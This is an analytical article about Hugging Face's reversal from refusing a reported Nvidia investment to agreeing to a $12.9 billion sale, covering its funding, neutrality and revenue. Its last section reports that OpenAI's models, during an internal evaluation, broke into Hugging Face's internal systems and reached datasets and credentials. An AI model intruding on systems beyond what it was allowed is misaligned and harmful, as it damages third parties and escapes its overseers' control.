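# Clément Delangue's reversal on selling Hugging Face to Nvidia

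## Hugging Face, its investors and why neutrality matters to it

Hugging Face is a New York company that runs the main public website for sharing AI models. In late 2025 it reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from the chip maker Nvidia, and in June 2026 its chief executive, Clément Delangue, reportedly said the company did not need to raise money. On 2 September 2026 it agreed to sell itself to Nvidia for about $12.9 billion.

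Delangue disputes the reporting on the earlier offer and does not call the sale a reversal. Whether it was one depends partly on who had already invested in the company and what those investors could do with their shares.

### From a chatbot to the Hub

Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, three French entrepreneurs living in New York, started the company in 2016 and named it after an emoji (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*). According to *Hugging Face*, a venture firm's profile of the company (Osman, Sewell and Balasinorwala, 2026), Delangue had worked on products at several young startups, all of which were eventually acquired; Chaumond had been an engineer in France's economy ministry; and Wolf had left academic research for patent law. The three came together in a study group for an online Stanford engineering course.

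Their first product was a chatbot for teenagers. In his launch note on Product Hunt, a site where developers announce new products, Delangue described an AI meant to be "fun and emotional" rather than useful. He also announced $1.2 million from investors including the basketball player Kevin Durant.

Hugging Face changed direction in late 2018, when Google released a language model called BERT. Within a week, the Hugging Face team had written and released a free version for PyTorch, a programming framework popular with AI researchers. Chaumond has said this settled what the company should do, and in 2019 it dropped the chatbot. Its main software product became Transformers, a free library of ready-made code that developers can use to download a model, run it and train it further on new data. The library is named after the transformer, the network design behind BERT and most language models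 since.

The Hub, Hugging Face's website, grew alongside the library. Anyone can use it to publish and download AI models, datasets and small applications. People usually compare it to GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in the company's announcement of the purchase that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the Hub, and that it holds more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. The dataset figure looks too low, since Osman and colleagues had already counted more than 730,000 in January 2026.

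### Open-weight models and the people who pay

A trained AI model is stored as a set of very large files of numbers, called parameters or weights. Someone who has the weights and a description of the network's structure can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on hardware they choose. With the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, customers send requests over the internet, and the company runs the model on hardware it chooses. Journalists often call open-weight models "open source", although stricter definitions of that term also require the training code and a description of the training data.

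People choose open-weight models mostly for control and cost. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the ability to audit and modify a model and to keep data private, and adds that open models often give more performance for the money.

Osman and colleagues write that Hugging Face's library and public Hub are free and that a minority of customers pay for extras. An individual subscription costs $9 a month. Teams pay from $20 per user per month for access controls and shared workspaces, and large organisations negotiate contracts that can include a private copy of the Hub on their own machines.

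Cloud services are the larger source of income, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*. A customer who has found a model on the Hub can rent a computer from Hugging Face to run it. The Next Web's *Hugging Face built a $4.5 billion empire on free AI models* lists prices from about three cents an hour for an ordinary processor to $80 an hour for a cluster of eight Nvidia H100s, which are GPUs, the type of chip that does most of the world's AI computing. More recently, Hugging Face has begun selling space on the efficient storage system its engineers had to build for the Hub's enormous files. In June 2026 the American AI lab Arcee moved its data there from Amazon. Hugging Face also receives referral fees from cloud companies it sends customers to, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

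According to Osman and colleagues, Hugging Face had a little over 2,000 enterprise customers in June 2025, while more than 50,000 organisations used the platform in some way. So even with revenue of roughly $150 million a year by mid-2026, the business depended on users who paid nothing, had come because so many others used it, and could move their files elsewhere if they stopped trusting the site.

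### What neutrality means in practice

For Hugging Face, neutrality means treating all model makers, cloud companies and chip makers alike on the Hub and in its software. Data Center Frontier's *Hugging Face Gets Hyperscalers and AI Vendors to Work (and Invest) Together* notes that Google, Microsoft and Amazon all publish models on the Hub even though they compete fiercely. Customers can rent cloud computing from Hugging Face or connect the Hub to an account they already have with Microsoft, Google or Amazon. They can also send requests through Hugging Face's billing system to outside firms that run the models for them.

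Supporting different companies' chips takes extra work, because a model that runs well on one chip may run slowly on another, or not at all, until someone writes code for the difference. Hugging Face maintains a library, Optimum, with separate packages for Nvidia, Intel and Amazon hardware, so that developers can switch hardware and keep the same model. Its Accelerate library does something similar for training.

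Users come to Hugging Face for its models, and model makers upload there to reach those users. A model maker would hesitate to upload to a site whose owner sold a rival model and could decide what visitors saw first. Hugging Face's executives told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the company's strength came from its neutrality, according to Gizmodo. *HUGGING FACE* (2026), from the French trade publication FW.MEDIA, argues that the harder an owner pushes its own products through the platform, the more it risks destroying the neutrality that made the platform worth buying.

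Even before the sale, Hugging Face's neutrality was closer to a policy of excluding nobody than to one of giving everybody equal support. Eric Hartford, who makes an open-weight model called Dolphin, told Forlini that the Transformers library is "the gatekeeper for model releases" and has long had "a natural bias for Nvidia" because so many people use Nvidia's chips. He did not think Hugging Face had any improper motive to favour Nvidia before the purchase. Hugging Face also ran a joint service with Nvidia that rented out large groups of GPUs for training.

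### The 2023 round

In August 2023 Hugging Face raised $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Salesforce Ventures, the investment arm of the business software company Salesforce, led the round. VentureBeat reported that Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm, IBM and the venture firm Sound Ventures also invested. Delangue told VentureBeat that he had never seen so many major cloud and hardware companies in one funding round, and stressed that the money came with "no strings attached, no commitment".

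A valuation is the price put on a whole company, either in an investment round or in a sale. Osman and colleagues give Hugging Face's 2023 valuation as $4.5 billion, including the $235 million that investors paid in that round. That money would have bought about 5.2% of the company (235 divided by 4,500), shared among nine investors. Each got a minority stake, meaning less than half of the company's shares. A minority stake can bring influence without control, but one this small brings very little.

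Nvidia supplied only part of the $235 million, although some reports say it supplied all of it. Latham & Watkins (2023), the law firm that advised Nvidia on the investment, lists its client among seven corporate investors. The headline of ITPro's *AI gold rush continues as Hugging Face snags $235 million from IBM* wrongly credits the whole sum to IBM, though the article also names Google, Amazon, Intel and Salesforce. The error about Nvidia matters because the round spread shares among competitors, whereas funding from Nvidia alone would have tied Hugging Face to a single chip maker.

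Spreading the shares suited both the investors and Hugging Face. In FW.MEDIA's grouping, Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm make processors, Amazon and Google rent out computing, and IBM and Salesforce build AI into the systems of large companies. All of them wanted to reach the developers who use the Hub. Many already used it regularly themselves, and ITPro quotes Delangue as saying that the investors had together shared over 1,000 open models and datasets. Each therefore had reason to keep the Hub healthy and to complain if Hugging Face began to favour another investor. Hugging Face could cite its range of investors whenever someone suspected it of taking sides.

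The price suggests that the investors cared more about this position than about income. The Information reported that the round valued Hugging Face at more than 100 times its annualized revenue.

Delangue told VentureBeat that Hugging Face had not planned to raise money at the time, either. It had reached its targets for the year before the summer, outsiders were showing interest, and it seemed "a good time to double down". By his own account, he had already once accepted money the company had not sought, because the offer was good. His reported remark in June 2026 that Hugging Face did not need to raise funds was therefore never much of a guide to what he would do when somebody made an offer.

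### A stake and a takeover

A takeover differs from a minority investment in who makes the decisions and who gets the money. An investor with a few percent can vote and ask questions, and may have some influence. A buyer of the whole company appoints the board, which can replace the managers, set prices and choose which chips the engineers support first. A large minority holder cannot give orders, but managers may be reluctant to displease it. Hugging Face gave concern about this kind of influence as its reason for avoiding a single dominant investor, according to OODA Loop's *Why AI start-up Hugging Face turned down a $500mn Nvidia deal*, which summarises the Financial Times's report of the refusal.

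A takeover also removes Nvidia's rivals AMD, Intel and Qualcomm as shareholders. They will receive part of Nvidia's $12.9 billion, as Deutscher notes, and give up whatever say they had in the company. In *NVIDIA Nears $12.9B Deal for Hugging Face, Escalating AI Ecosystem Strategy*, Futurum Group describes hardware neutrality as the basis of Hugging Face's brand and expects outright ownership by the dominant GPU maker to test it.

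An investment round usually gives the company cash to spend on staff and computers, while the price paid in a sale goes to the shareholders. A company can have all the cash it needs and still have owners who are willing to sell, so "we do not need to raise money" and "we have agreed to sell" can both be true.

Osman and colleagues quote a 2022 Forbes interview in which Delangue said he hoped Hugging Face would be the first company to list on the stock exchange under an emoji instead of a three-letter ticker. They add that he had turned down several offers to buy the company. A listing would have let early investors cash out without giving control of the Hub to a company that competes with its users.

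### What Nvidia gains from open-weight models

Nvidia has shared more than 500 free models and 250 free datasets on the Hub and is the site's largest contributor, according to Huang's announcement. *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports* (Nolan, 2026) explains the commercial reason. Anyone who downloads a model has to run it somewhere, usually on Nvidia's GPUs, whether in their own building or in a rented data centre, so free models create demand for the chips Nvidia sells.

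This demand has become more valuable to Nvidia as its biggest customers try to buy less. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic are all developing their own chips. When one of them moves a closed model onto its own hardware, Nvidia loses the demand from all of that model's customers. Users of open-weight models are spread across thousands of companies, few of which could design a chip. Many also depend on CUDA, the Nvidia software that programmers use to control its GPUs, and would have to rework and retest their systems to stop using it.

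Nvidia doesn't need to own the Hub for any of this. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on Nvidia chips is worth the same to Nvidia whoever runs the website, which helps to explain why a small stake was enough in 2023. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Deutscher that owning the Hub will let Nvidia see which models and designs are gaining ground "weeks before they hit mainstream tech news" and plan future chips accordingly. Nolan says ownership could also give Nvidia a use for spare computing capacity. Nvidia has guaranteed cloud deals for some customers, and Hugging Face's users could rent any capacity those customers leave idle.

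But open-weight models will also run on AMD or Intel chips once the software is good enough, and Hugging Face writes some of that software. A neutral Hub serves Nvidia well as long as most developers would choose Nvidia's chips anyway. If developers began to prefer other chips, Nvidia would own a company whose engineers were helping them switch.

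## Late 2025: the $500 million Nvidia offer

In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had offered in late 2025 to invest $500 million in Hugging Face at a $7 billion valuation, and that Hugging Face had turned the offer down. Nearly everything outsiders know about the offer comes from that article, which drew on unnamed people and the company itself.

### Who told the Financial Times what

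According to OODA Loop, the newspaper learned of the offer from "people familiar with the proposal". They could work for either company, an existing investor, or a bank or law firm that saw the documents. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Raises Bet on Open-Source AI With $13B Hugging Face Deal* attributes the amount, the valuation and the refusal to these sources.

Hugging Face declined to comment on the deal but told the newspaper it did not want a single dominant investor who could sway its decisions. Nvidia declined to comment.

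Hugging Face confirmed neither the offer nor the refusal. It answered a question about a particular deal by stating a general policy, which readers took as the reason for the refusal. That inference is reasonable, since a company with no such deal to explain would have had little reason to mention dominant investors, but later accounts often don't say it is an inference. Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will ‘Remain an Open Platform’*, for instance, runs the refusal and the statement together, as if Hugging Face had told the newspaper why it refused.

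Later accounts also disagree about who refused. The Next Web credits Thomas Wolf, one of Delangue's two co-founders, while others credit Delangue. OODA Loop names only the company. As chief executive, Delangue was almost certainly involved, but neither OODA Loop nor Gizmodo attributes the statement about dominant investors to him.

Some of the coverage gets basic facts wrong. Gizmodo places the offer in 2026, the year its article appeared. The summary attached to *Nvidia is reportedly in talks to buy Hugging Face for $12.9bn* (Dina, 2026) says Hugging Face declined Nvidia's investment three years before the takeover talks, but Hugging Face accepted Nvidia's money that year, in the 2023 round.

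TechRepublic's *Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face Bet* credits the news of the refused offer to The Information, which reported in August 2026 that Nvidia had reached a deal to buy the company. TechRepublic's details match the Financial Times's, so it probably confused the two publications. The mistake could lead readers to think that two newsrooms had established the offer separately, when the many articles that mention it add little to the evidence.

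### The size of the stake

Nvidia's $500 million would have bought about 7.1% of Hugging Face (500 ÷ 7,000) if the $7 billion valuation included the new money. If it didn't, the company would have been worth $7.5 billion after the investment, and Nvidia's share would have been about 6.7% (500 ÷ 7,500). The $4.5 billion valuation from 2023 included the money raised in that round, so 7.1% is the better guess if the Financial Times's sources counted the same way.

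Nvidia already owned some shares from the 2023 funding round. The size of its stake is not public, but the nine investors in that round together bought only about 5.2% of the company. If they had split the round equally, Nvidia would have held about 0.6% before the new investment and roughly 7.7% after it. Even if Nvidia had bought the entire 2023 round, the new investment would have raised its stake to only about 12%, assuming it had bought no other shares.

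None of these figures comes close to a controlling stake. An anonymous account of the sale, *The $500M No That Became a $12.9B Yes*, wrongly describes the stake Delangue turned down as "controlling". At a price of $7 billion, half the company would have cost $3.5 billion, seven times Nvidia's reported offer. A shareholder can sometimes control a company with less than half of it, for example through shares with extra votes, but the reported terms include no such arrangement.

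The confusion probably comes from the word "dominant" in Hugging Face's statement. An investor can be dominant in the sense of holding far more than any other investor, but still be unable to outvote the founders and everyone else combined.

### How a 7% shareholder could sway decisions

Forlini, citing the Financial Times, writes that the investment would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder and that the founders wanted the platform to stay independent. Outsiders cannot check the ranking because Hugging Face does not publish a list of its shareholders. A 7% stake would not necessarily have been the largest, since early venture investors often hold more than that years later, even after new shares have diluted them. The founders may also have held more than 7% each, in which case "largest minority shareholder" would have to mean the largest outside investor.

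A fairly small stake has made an investor the largest shareholder in an AI company before. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips, invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral. This made ASML Mistral's largest shareholder, with about 11%, according to *Nvidia buys Hugging Face and France had nothing to sell* (2026). ASML's stake gave the companies that use Mistral's models little reason to worry because ASML doesn't compete with them, but Nvidia competes directly with companies whose chips Hugging Face supports.

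Some of those companies, including AMD, were also shareholders. If the 2023 investors had split their round equally, Nvidia and AMD would have held the same small stake before the new investment, and Nvidia's would have been about fourteen times the size of AMD's afterwards. The real split was surely less even, but Nvidia's stake would still have grown relative to AMD's. Hugging Face could no longer have answered suspicions of favouritism by pointing to its mix of investors.

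Nvidia's investment could have affected Hugging Face even if Nvidia never gave it orders. If AMD and Nvidia each released a chip in the same month, and Hugging Face had enough engineers to prepare its software for only one of them straight away, its managers would know which chip came from their biggest outside investor. They might choose Nvidia's even without the investment, because more of their users would buy it. But AMD couldn't tell whether they had chosen it for the users' sake or the investor's, and might contribute less to Hugging Face's libraries as a result.

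The amount invested mattered as well as the percentage. The Stack's *Nvidia confirms $12.9bn deal for Hugging Face* puts Hugging Face's total funding at $395 million. Nvidia's $500 million would have brought that to $895 million, about 56% of it from Nvidia's investment. A company that needs more money later usually goes first to its largest backers, and other investors take it as a bad sign if those backers decline. Managers therefore have a reason to keep a large backer happy well before they need more money.

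Large investors tend to negotiate rights beyond their votes, such as a board seat, regular access to the accounts, or a chance to match any takeover bid. A board seat would have let Nvidia hear about Hugging Face's plans with AMD or Intel, and would have mattered far more than whether the stake was 6.7% or 7.1%. A right to match bids could have discouraged other companies from bidding. OODA Loop, Forlini and The Daily Upside give no such terms, and without them nobody can say how much influence the offer would have brought.

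Eric Hartford, the Dolphin developer, expected a Hugging Face owned by Nvidia to be "unnaturally incentivized" to favour its owner, which he attributed to "the dynamics of ownership" and not to any conspiracy. Hugging Face arguably already had reason to support Nvidia's chips first, regardless of who owned it, because they were popular with developers. That reason would fade if developers switched to other chips, but the incentive from ownership would remain. Hartford was talking about the takeover, but his argument also applies, more weakly, to a 7% stake.

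### How people read the refusal at the time

The Financial Times called the refusal striking because technology investors were then rushing to put billions into AI companies at "frothy valuations". It attributed the decision to Hugging Face's position as an "influential arbiter" in the AI industry. On this reading, accepting $500 million from Nvidia might have made Nvidia's rivals trust Hugging Face less.

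Parsers VC's *Hugging Face Prioritizes Openness, Rejects Nvidia's $500M Bid*, an unsigned article from February 2026, went further in the same direction, presenting the refusal as a choice in favour of the company's developers and a sign of the limits to Nvidia's strategy of investing in every part of the AI business. It also said that Hugging Face could not accept "an exclusive bond with one vendor", though OODA Loop's version of the original report doesn't mention exclusivity. The article is a weak source for what happened between the companies, but better evidence that the refusal earned Hugging Face a reputation as a company that would give up a great deal of money to stay independent.

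Hugging Face could afford to refuse. Parsers VC says it had become profitable in 2025, and Delangue had said in November that about half the money it had raised was still in the bank. The refusal is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of principle than it would be from a company running out of cash, which would give up more by refusing.

Price could also have played a part. A valuation of $7 billion was about 56% above the 2023 figure, or 44% excluding the new money. That was a modest rise over more than two years in which investors were paying ever more for AI companies, and founders who expected rapid growth might have thought the offer too low. The company's statement to the Financial Times concerned influence and did not mention price, so the evidence favours influence as the reason, but the refusal alone does not show which terms the owners objected to.

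Hugging Face's reason for refusing the $500 million became important once Nvidia bought the whole company. Selling later at a much higher valuation would be consistent with a refusal made only because the price was too low, but it is harder to reconcile with one made because Nvidia would have had too much influence. In August 2026, with the takeover already in the news, The Next Web still described the refusal as a signal that independence had mattered more than quick capital.

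Hugging Face had told the newspaper what kind of investor it did not want, but it had not promised to stay independent.

### Delangue's response

Delangue addressed the story at a press briefing on 3 September 2026, the day after the two companies signed their agreement. According to Forlini, he did not confirm the $500 million offer, but said earlier reporting on Hugging Face's fundraising could be "quite far from reality" because the company never comments publicly on the subject. She also quotes him as saying that Hugging Face had always received "quite a lot of offers for acquisitions" and had turned them down.

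Channel Insider's *Nvidia Buys Hugging Face in $12.9 Billion AI Deal* (2026) gives a slightly different account of the same briefing, in which Delangue said the company does not typically comment on fundraising conversations that come to nothing and described much of the previous reporting as "quite far from the reality". It adds that Hugging Face had refused many approaches from would-be investors and buyers over the years before deciding that summer that Nvidia was the right long-term home.

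The differences are small, but they affect what Delangue was denying. Forlini's version could be a general complaint that stories about private fundraising are often wrong. Channel Insider's sounds more like a challenge to the Nvidia story, which the reporters had presumably just put to him. The two versions also differ on what Hugging Face had refused. If Delangue said it had turned down investors as well as buyers, refusing Nvidia's $500 million would fit his account of the company's history. The words Forlini quotes directly cover only offers to buy the company, not minority investments.

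In neither account does he identify an error. Several different things could have been wrong with the January story:

- Nvidia might have made no offer at all. The refusal would then be a fiction, and the comparison with the later sale would lose its starting point.
- The two sides might have discussed an investment without Nvidia ever making a formal offer. Channel Insider's phrase about conversations that came to nothing would fit this. Hugging Face could still have ended the talks because it disliked the idea of a dominant investor.
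- The amount or the valuation might have been wrong. The stake would then have been larger or smaller than 7%.
- Hugging Face might have refused for some other reason, such as price. This correction would help Delangue most, because it would remove the conflict between the refusal and the sale.

Nvidia probably did make the offer. The Financial Times's sources gave a specific amount and valuation, and neither company denied the story when the newspaper approached them. Hugging Face responded with its view of dominant investors, which would have been an odd response if there had been no offer. At a press briefing in September, Delangue had an obvious reason to say that Nvidia had never made the offer, if that was true, but he complained about the reporting in general instead.

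Delangue may have had innocent reasons for being vague. Many companies refuse to discuss any fundraising story, because if they denied only the false ones, their silence would confirm the rest. He might also have owed Nvidia confidentiality about earlier talks, and he had just agreed to sell it his company. He may well have known of a real mistake that he was not free to correct. But outsiders cannot check an unspecified complaint, and it cannot outweigh a detailed report that neither company has specifically denied.

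The offer and the refusal therefore probably happened much as the Financial Times described. The $500 million and $7 billion figures come from the newspaper's unnamed sources and could be somewhat off. The motive is less certain than either figure, since Hugging Face never explicitly said that it had refused the offer for fear of Nvidia's influence.

In January 2026, Hugging Face told the Financial Times directly that it did not want one investor able to sway its decisions, so that statement does not depend on the unnamed sources who described the offer. Neither Forlini nor Channel Insider reports Delangue taking it back. In September, the company agreed to sell all of its shares to Nvidia.

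## June 2026: revenue growth and the statement that no money was needed

The claim that Delangue saw no need to raise money in June 2026 comes from the New York news outlet Observer, in its article on the sale to Nvidia. The account is second-hand, and without the original interview or post, his exact words, the date and the question he was answering remain uncertain.

### Where the remark may have come from

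On 22 June Delangue appeared on stage with Olivier Pomel, who runs the software company Datadog and was one of Hugging Face's first personal investors. The published summary of their talk, *Fireside Chat with Datadog CEO Olivier Pomel* (2026), lists its chapters, main points and figures, none of which concerns fundraising.

The statement more likely comes from a 25 June post in which Delangue announced that Hugging Face had reached an annual run-rate of $100 million. He added that 97% of users paid nothing and called the business sustainable. A sustainable business doesn't need new investors to survive, so Observer may have been paraphrasing this post or an interview about it.

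Two longer interviews with Delangue came out in July. On TechCrunch's podcast Equity, he discussed Hugging Face's preference for using its capital efficiently, according to the summary in *Clem Delangue* (Podcast Alpha, 2026). In an interview with the venture firm a16z, he talked about passing $100 million and about why the AI industry needs competition rather than consolidation, according to the description of *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026).

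As Observer reports it, Delangue's June remark was about raising money and did not rule out a sale. He had made no promise about who would own Hugging Face. His case against consolidation is arguably harder to reconcile with what followed. He had also told Pomel that it was "kind of scary" to think of a few Silicon Valley companies building AI for everyone else. But he was talking about the companies that make the leading closed models, and he could believe that and still think Nvidia's money would help their open competitors.

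Delangue may have taken the first step towards a sale very soon after the remark. He later told CNBC that he had approached Huang about a deal over the summer, according to Euronews (2026). Someone who heard him in June could reasonably have expected Hugging Face to carry on as it was, but Delangue could fairly reply that he had been asked only about funding, if that was the question.

### The cash

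Hugging Face had plenty of money for its existing business. At a New York conference in November 2025, Delangue said that half of its funding was unspent. That half came to around $200 million, going by SiliconANGLE's *AI model hub Hugging Face exploring sale at $13B valuation* (2026). He also said at the conference that the industry was in an "LLM (large language model) bubble" that might burst in 2026. If he believed that, he had good reason to keep a large reserve.

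The funding history gives a rough idea of how long the reserve would have lasted. Hugging Face had raised about $395 million by August 2023, including $235 million that month, and took no outside investment afterwards. If all the money from that round went to the company, it held between $235 million and $395 million just after the round. To have $200 million left in November 2025, it must have spent $35 million to $195 million more than it earned over 27 months, or $1.3 million to $7.2 million a month.

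Even at the top of that range, $200 million would have lasted until early 2028. About $150 million would have remained in June 2026, unless Hugging Face had sharply increased its spending or paid a lot for another company. So the reported remark was probably true, at least if Delangue meant that Hugging Face could pay its bills.

### What a run-rate measures

A run-rate is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Delangue's $100 million therefore means Hugging Face was taking in about $8.3 million a month, a level it may have reached only recently. On 24 August The Information (2026) reported that annualized revenue had risen 50% to $150 million, or $12.5 million a month.

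Multiplying one month's revenue by twelve also multiplies anything unusual about that month. If a customer rents $1 million of computing for one month to train a model, Hugging Face earns $1 million, but its run-rate for that month rises by $12 million. The increase from $100 million to $150 million is about $4.2 million of extra revenue in one month. A few large computing jobs could account for much of it, as could thousands of new subscriptions, but subscriptions would be far better evidence of lasting growth.

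A full year's revenue would include good and slow months, and a customer who left in March would add nothing to it after that. Two monthly figures cannot show how many customers stay, and they make growth look easy to project. If Hugging Face kept growing by 50% every two months, its run-rate would pass $1.7 billion within a year, which nobody seems to expect. The State of AI, a blog that argues Nvidia's price was more reasonable than it looked, concedes that such growth cannot last.

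The research firm Sacra and Delangue's interview with a16z both describe the $100 million as "annual recurring revenue". Strictly, that term covers only subscriptions and contracts that customers are expected to keep paying for. The computer rentals that bring in much of Hugging Face's income can stop when a customer's project ends. Companies often use "annual recurring revenue" and "run-rate" loosely, but $100 million of truly recurring revenue would be more secure than a $100 million run-rate.

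The August figure's origin is also in some doubt, because it became public while Hugging Face was negotiating its sale, when a high number would have helped the sellers. It could still be correct, and Nvidia would have examined the accounts before paying. Fortune's (2026) calculation that Nvidia paid about 86 times annualized revenue depends on this figure.

### The earlier figures are estimates

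Delangue announced a revenue figure in June, although SiliconANGLE wrote in August that Hugging Face had never disclosed one. For earlier years, outsiders have to rely mostly on estimates. Sacra estimates that the revenue run-rate was $81 million at the end of 2025, after growing by about half in each of the previous two years.

| Date | Annual run-rate | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| August 2023 | about $30 million | Sacra, estimate |
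| End of 2023 | $35 million | Sacra, estimate |
| End of 2024 | $53 million | Sacra, estimate |
| End of 2025 | $81 million | Sacra, estimate |
| June 2026 | $100 million | Delangue's post |
| August 2026 | $150 million | The Information |

On these figures, revenue grew by about 3.6% a month in the first half of 2026 and then by about 22% a month over the summer. Growth can accelerate that abruptly, but the table's figures come first from an outside estimate, then from the company and then from a news report, and these sources may count revenue differently.

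If the run-rate rose steadily between the dates in the table, a rough estimate of Hugging Face's revenue for the twelve months to August 2026 is $95 million, more than a third below the $150 million headline figure.

Sacra's estimates could be very inaccurate. In an earlier profile, Sacra estimated the run-rate at $70 million at the end of 2023, twice its current estimate for the same date. Sacra attributed most of the growth to consulting contracts with large AI companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft.

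The lower figure fits better with Victor and Efrati's report, in *Salesforce Leads Financing of AI Startup at More Than $4 Billion Valuation*, that the 2023 valuation was more than 100 times annualized revenue. At the final valuation of $4.5 billion, annualized revenue must have been below $45 million in August 2023. It would have had to grow by more than half in about four months to reach $70 million by December.

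### Was Hugging Face profitable?

Parsers VC's claim that Hugging Face became profitable in 2025 conflicts with later accounts. Fortune (2026) wrote in late August 2026 that the company had said it was nearing profitability, and according to The State of AI, Delangue told reporters the same.

Both claims could be true if Hugging Face made a profit for part of 2025 and then hired more people or bought more computing. The definitions of profit could also differ, since some companies leave out the cost of paying employees in shares. Hugging Face does not publish accounts that would settle the question. "Close to profitable" is the safer description because it is more recent and more modest. Delangue's word "sustainable" fits either claim, since a company with $150 million in the bank can sustain a small loss for years.

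Fast revenue growth doesn't necessarily bring a company much closer to profit. When a customer rents a GPU through Hugging Face, Hugging Face has to pay for that GPU too. If it kept 20 cents of each dollar, an extra $50 million of computing revenue would leave only $10 million for salaries and everything else. Subscriptions usually leave much more, because adding a subscriber to existing software costs little. The reports of a $150 million run-rate don't include a breakdown between computing and subscriptions.

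Storage is another large cost. Hugging Face holds hundreds of petabytes of files (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and its storage bill isn't public. Large cloud companies have charged roughly two cents per gigabyte per month for standard storage. At that price, 100 petabytes would cost $24 million a year and 300 petabytes would cost $72 million, nearly three quarters of the run-rate Delangue announced in June.

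Hugging Face almost certainly pays less than that. Large customers negotiate discounts, and its engineers built a system that finds identical pieces in different files and stores each piece only once. This saves space because people often upload several versions of the same model or dataset. Another summary of the June talk, also titled *Fireside Chat with Datadog CEO Olivier Pomel*, describes the system as three times more efficient than Amazon's main storage service. If that means it needs a third of the space, the $72 million bill would fall to $24 million.

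Hugging Face added three petabytes of private models and datasets in one week that June, according to the same talk. It can charge for private storage, so that growth brings revenue as well as costs. Public files are a heavier burden because Hugging Face pays to store them and deliver each download, while most of their users pay nothing.

### Paying the bills and paying for growth

A company that breaks even can pay for its present business but has no surplus to spend on expansion, so to expand it has to use its savings, borrow, sell shares or find a buyer. Hugging Face would have to pay for new computers and storage, and for the engineers to run them, months or years before new customers had paid enough to cover the cost.

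Delangue's ambitions were large compared with his savings. In June he told Pomel that Hugging Face had 15 million AI builders, his term for its users, and that his "dream" was a world with 100 million within a few years. Forlini reports that at the press briefing on 3 September he called 100 million Hugging Face's goal and said Nvidia's support would improve its chances of getting there faster. By then Nvidia put the number of users at 18 million. If both companies counted the same way, Hugging Face had gained three million users in about ten weeks, and at that pace it would need more than five years to reach 100 million.

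If Hugging Face had 100 million users and 97% still used the Hub for free, it would have 97 million non-paying users to serve, up from about 14.5 million in June. The number of paying users would grow from 450,000 to 3 million. At June's average of about $220 a year each, they would bring in more than $650 million a year. Growth on that scale might eventually pay for itself, but Hugging Face would have to build much of the capacity before it knew whether the customers would come.

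Paying for computing power would use up Hugging Face's savings even faster. At its listed price of $80 an hour for eight Nvidia H100s, the $200 million it had in November 2025 would rent about 2,300 chips for one year, with nothing left for staff or storage. Hugging Face can get chips for less than it charges customers, but even at half the price it could afford fewer than 5,000. An analyst at S&P Global said more generally in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) that the company probably needed deeper pockets to grow.

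After the sale, Delangue said the platform "needs more compute, more support" (The Next Web, 2026). Both that and his June statement that the company didn't need money can therefore be true. But he was already talking about 100 million builders in June, so the cost of expanding was foreseeable then. His June answer was sound if the question was whether Hugging Face needed money to keep going. If he was asked whether it had enough for everything he hoped to do, he had either changed his mind by September or been too optimistic in June.

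## July 2026: a break-in, a request for computing power and an open letter

On 16 July 2026, three weeks after Delangue had called Hugging Face's business sustainable, the company announced that an AI system had broken into its internal computers. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had done it during an internal evaluation. In response, Delangue asked OpenAI for a large amount of computing power. That same week, Hugging Face and Nvidia both signed an open letter defending open-weight models. Delangue approached Huang about a sale soon afterwards, so the break-in and the letter are both possible reasons.

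### The damage

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials that the company's services used. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models, datasets or applications on the Hub, and it verified that the software packages it distributes were clean. It was still working out whether the intruder had seen any customers' or partners' data.

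Altered files would have been much worse, because anyone who downloaded a tampered model would have taken the tampering with them.

The company rebuilt the affected machines, brought in outside investigators and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, the codes that let software log in to their accounts. The disclosure doesn't give the cost of any of this. In his later interviews with CBS and CNBC, Delangue didn't say that the break-in had driven customers away or left the company short of money.

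### A Chinese model for the investigation

Hugging Face's staff had to review a record of more than 17,000 actions to find out what had happened. They first tried leading commercial models, which run on the providers' computers. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the record contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

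The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, so they didn't have to send the attacker's data, or the credentials mentioned in it, to anyone else. Hugging Face said AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days.

Delangue later said Hugging Face had used "the American version of a Chinese model", one that Nvidia had improved, according to the transcript in CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026). The July disclosure names only Z.ai's original model. Both accounts could be right if the staff used Nvidia's version and the company credited only the original developer. In that case, Hugging Face relied partly on Nvidia's work to investigate the attack, weeks before it agreed to sell itself to Nvidia.

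Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other companies to keep a capable model ready on their own machines. Delangue went further on CBS, saying that concentrating AI "behind closed doors" doesn't work and that open models are the only way for defenders to protect themselves.

The incident supports the company's advice better than it supports Delangue's claim. A provider could give approved security teams a model with fewer restrictions, but they would still have to send it their most sensitive records.

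### The request for $100 million of computing

Delangue's first public response to OpenAI was mild. On 21 July he said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record. Four days later, after meeting OpenAI executives, he posted two requests on X, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). He asked OpenAI to release its agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what they did, so that researchers could study them. He also asked it to provide $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences.

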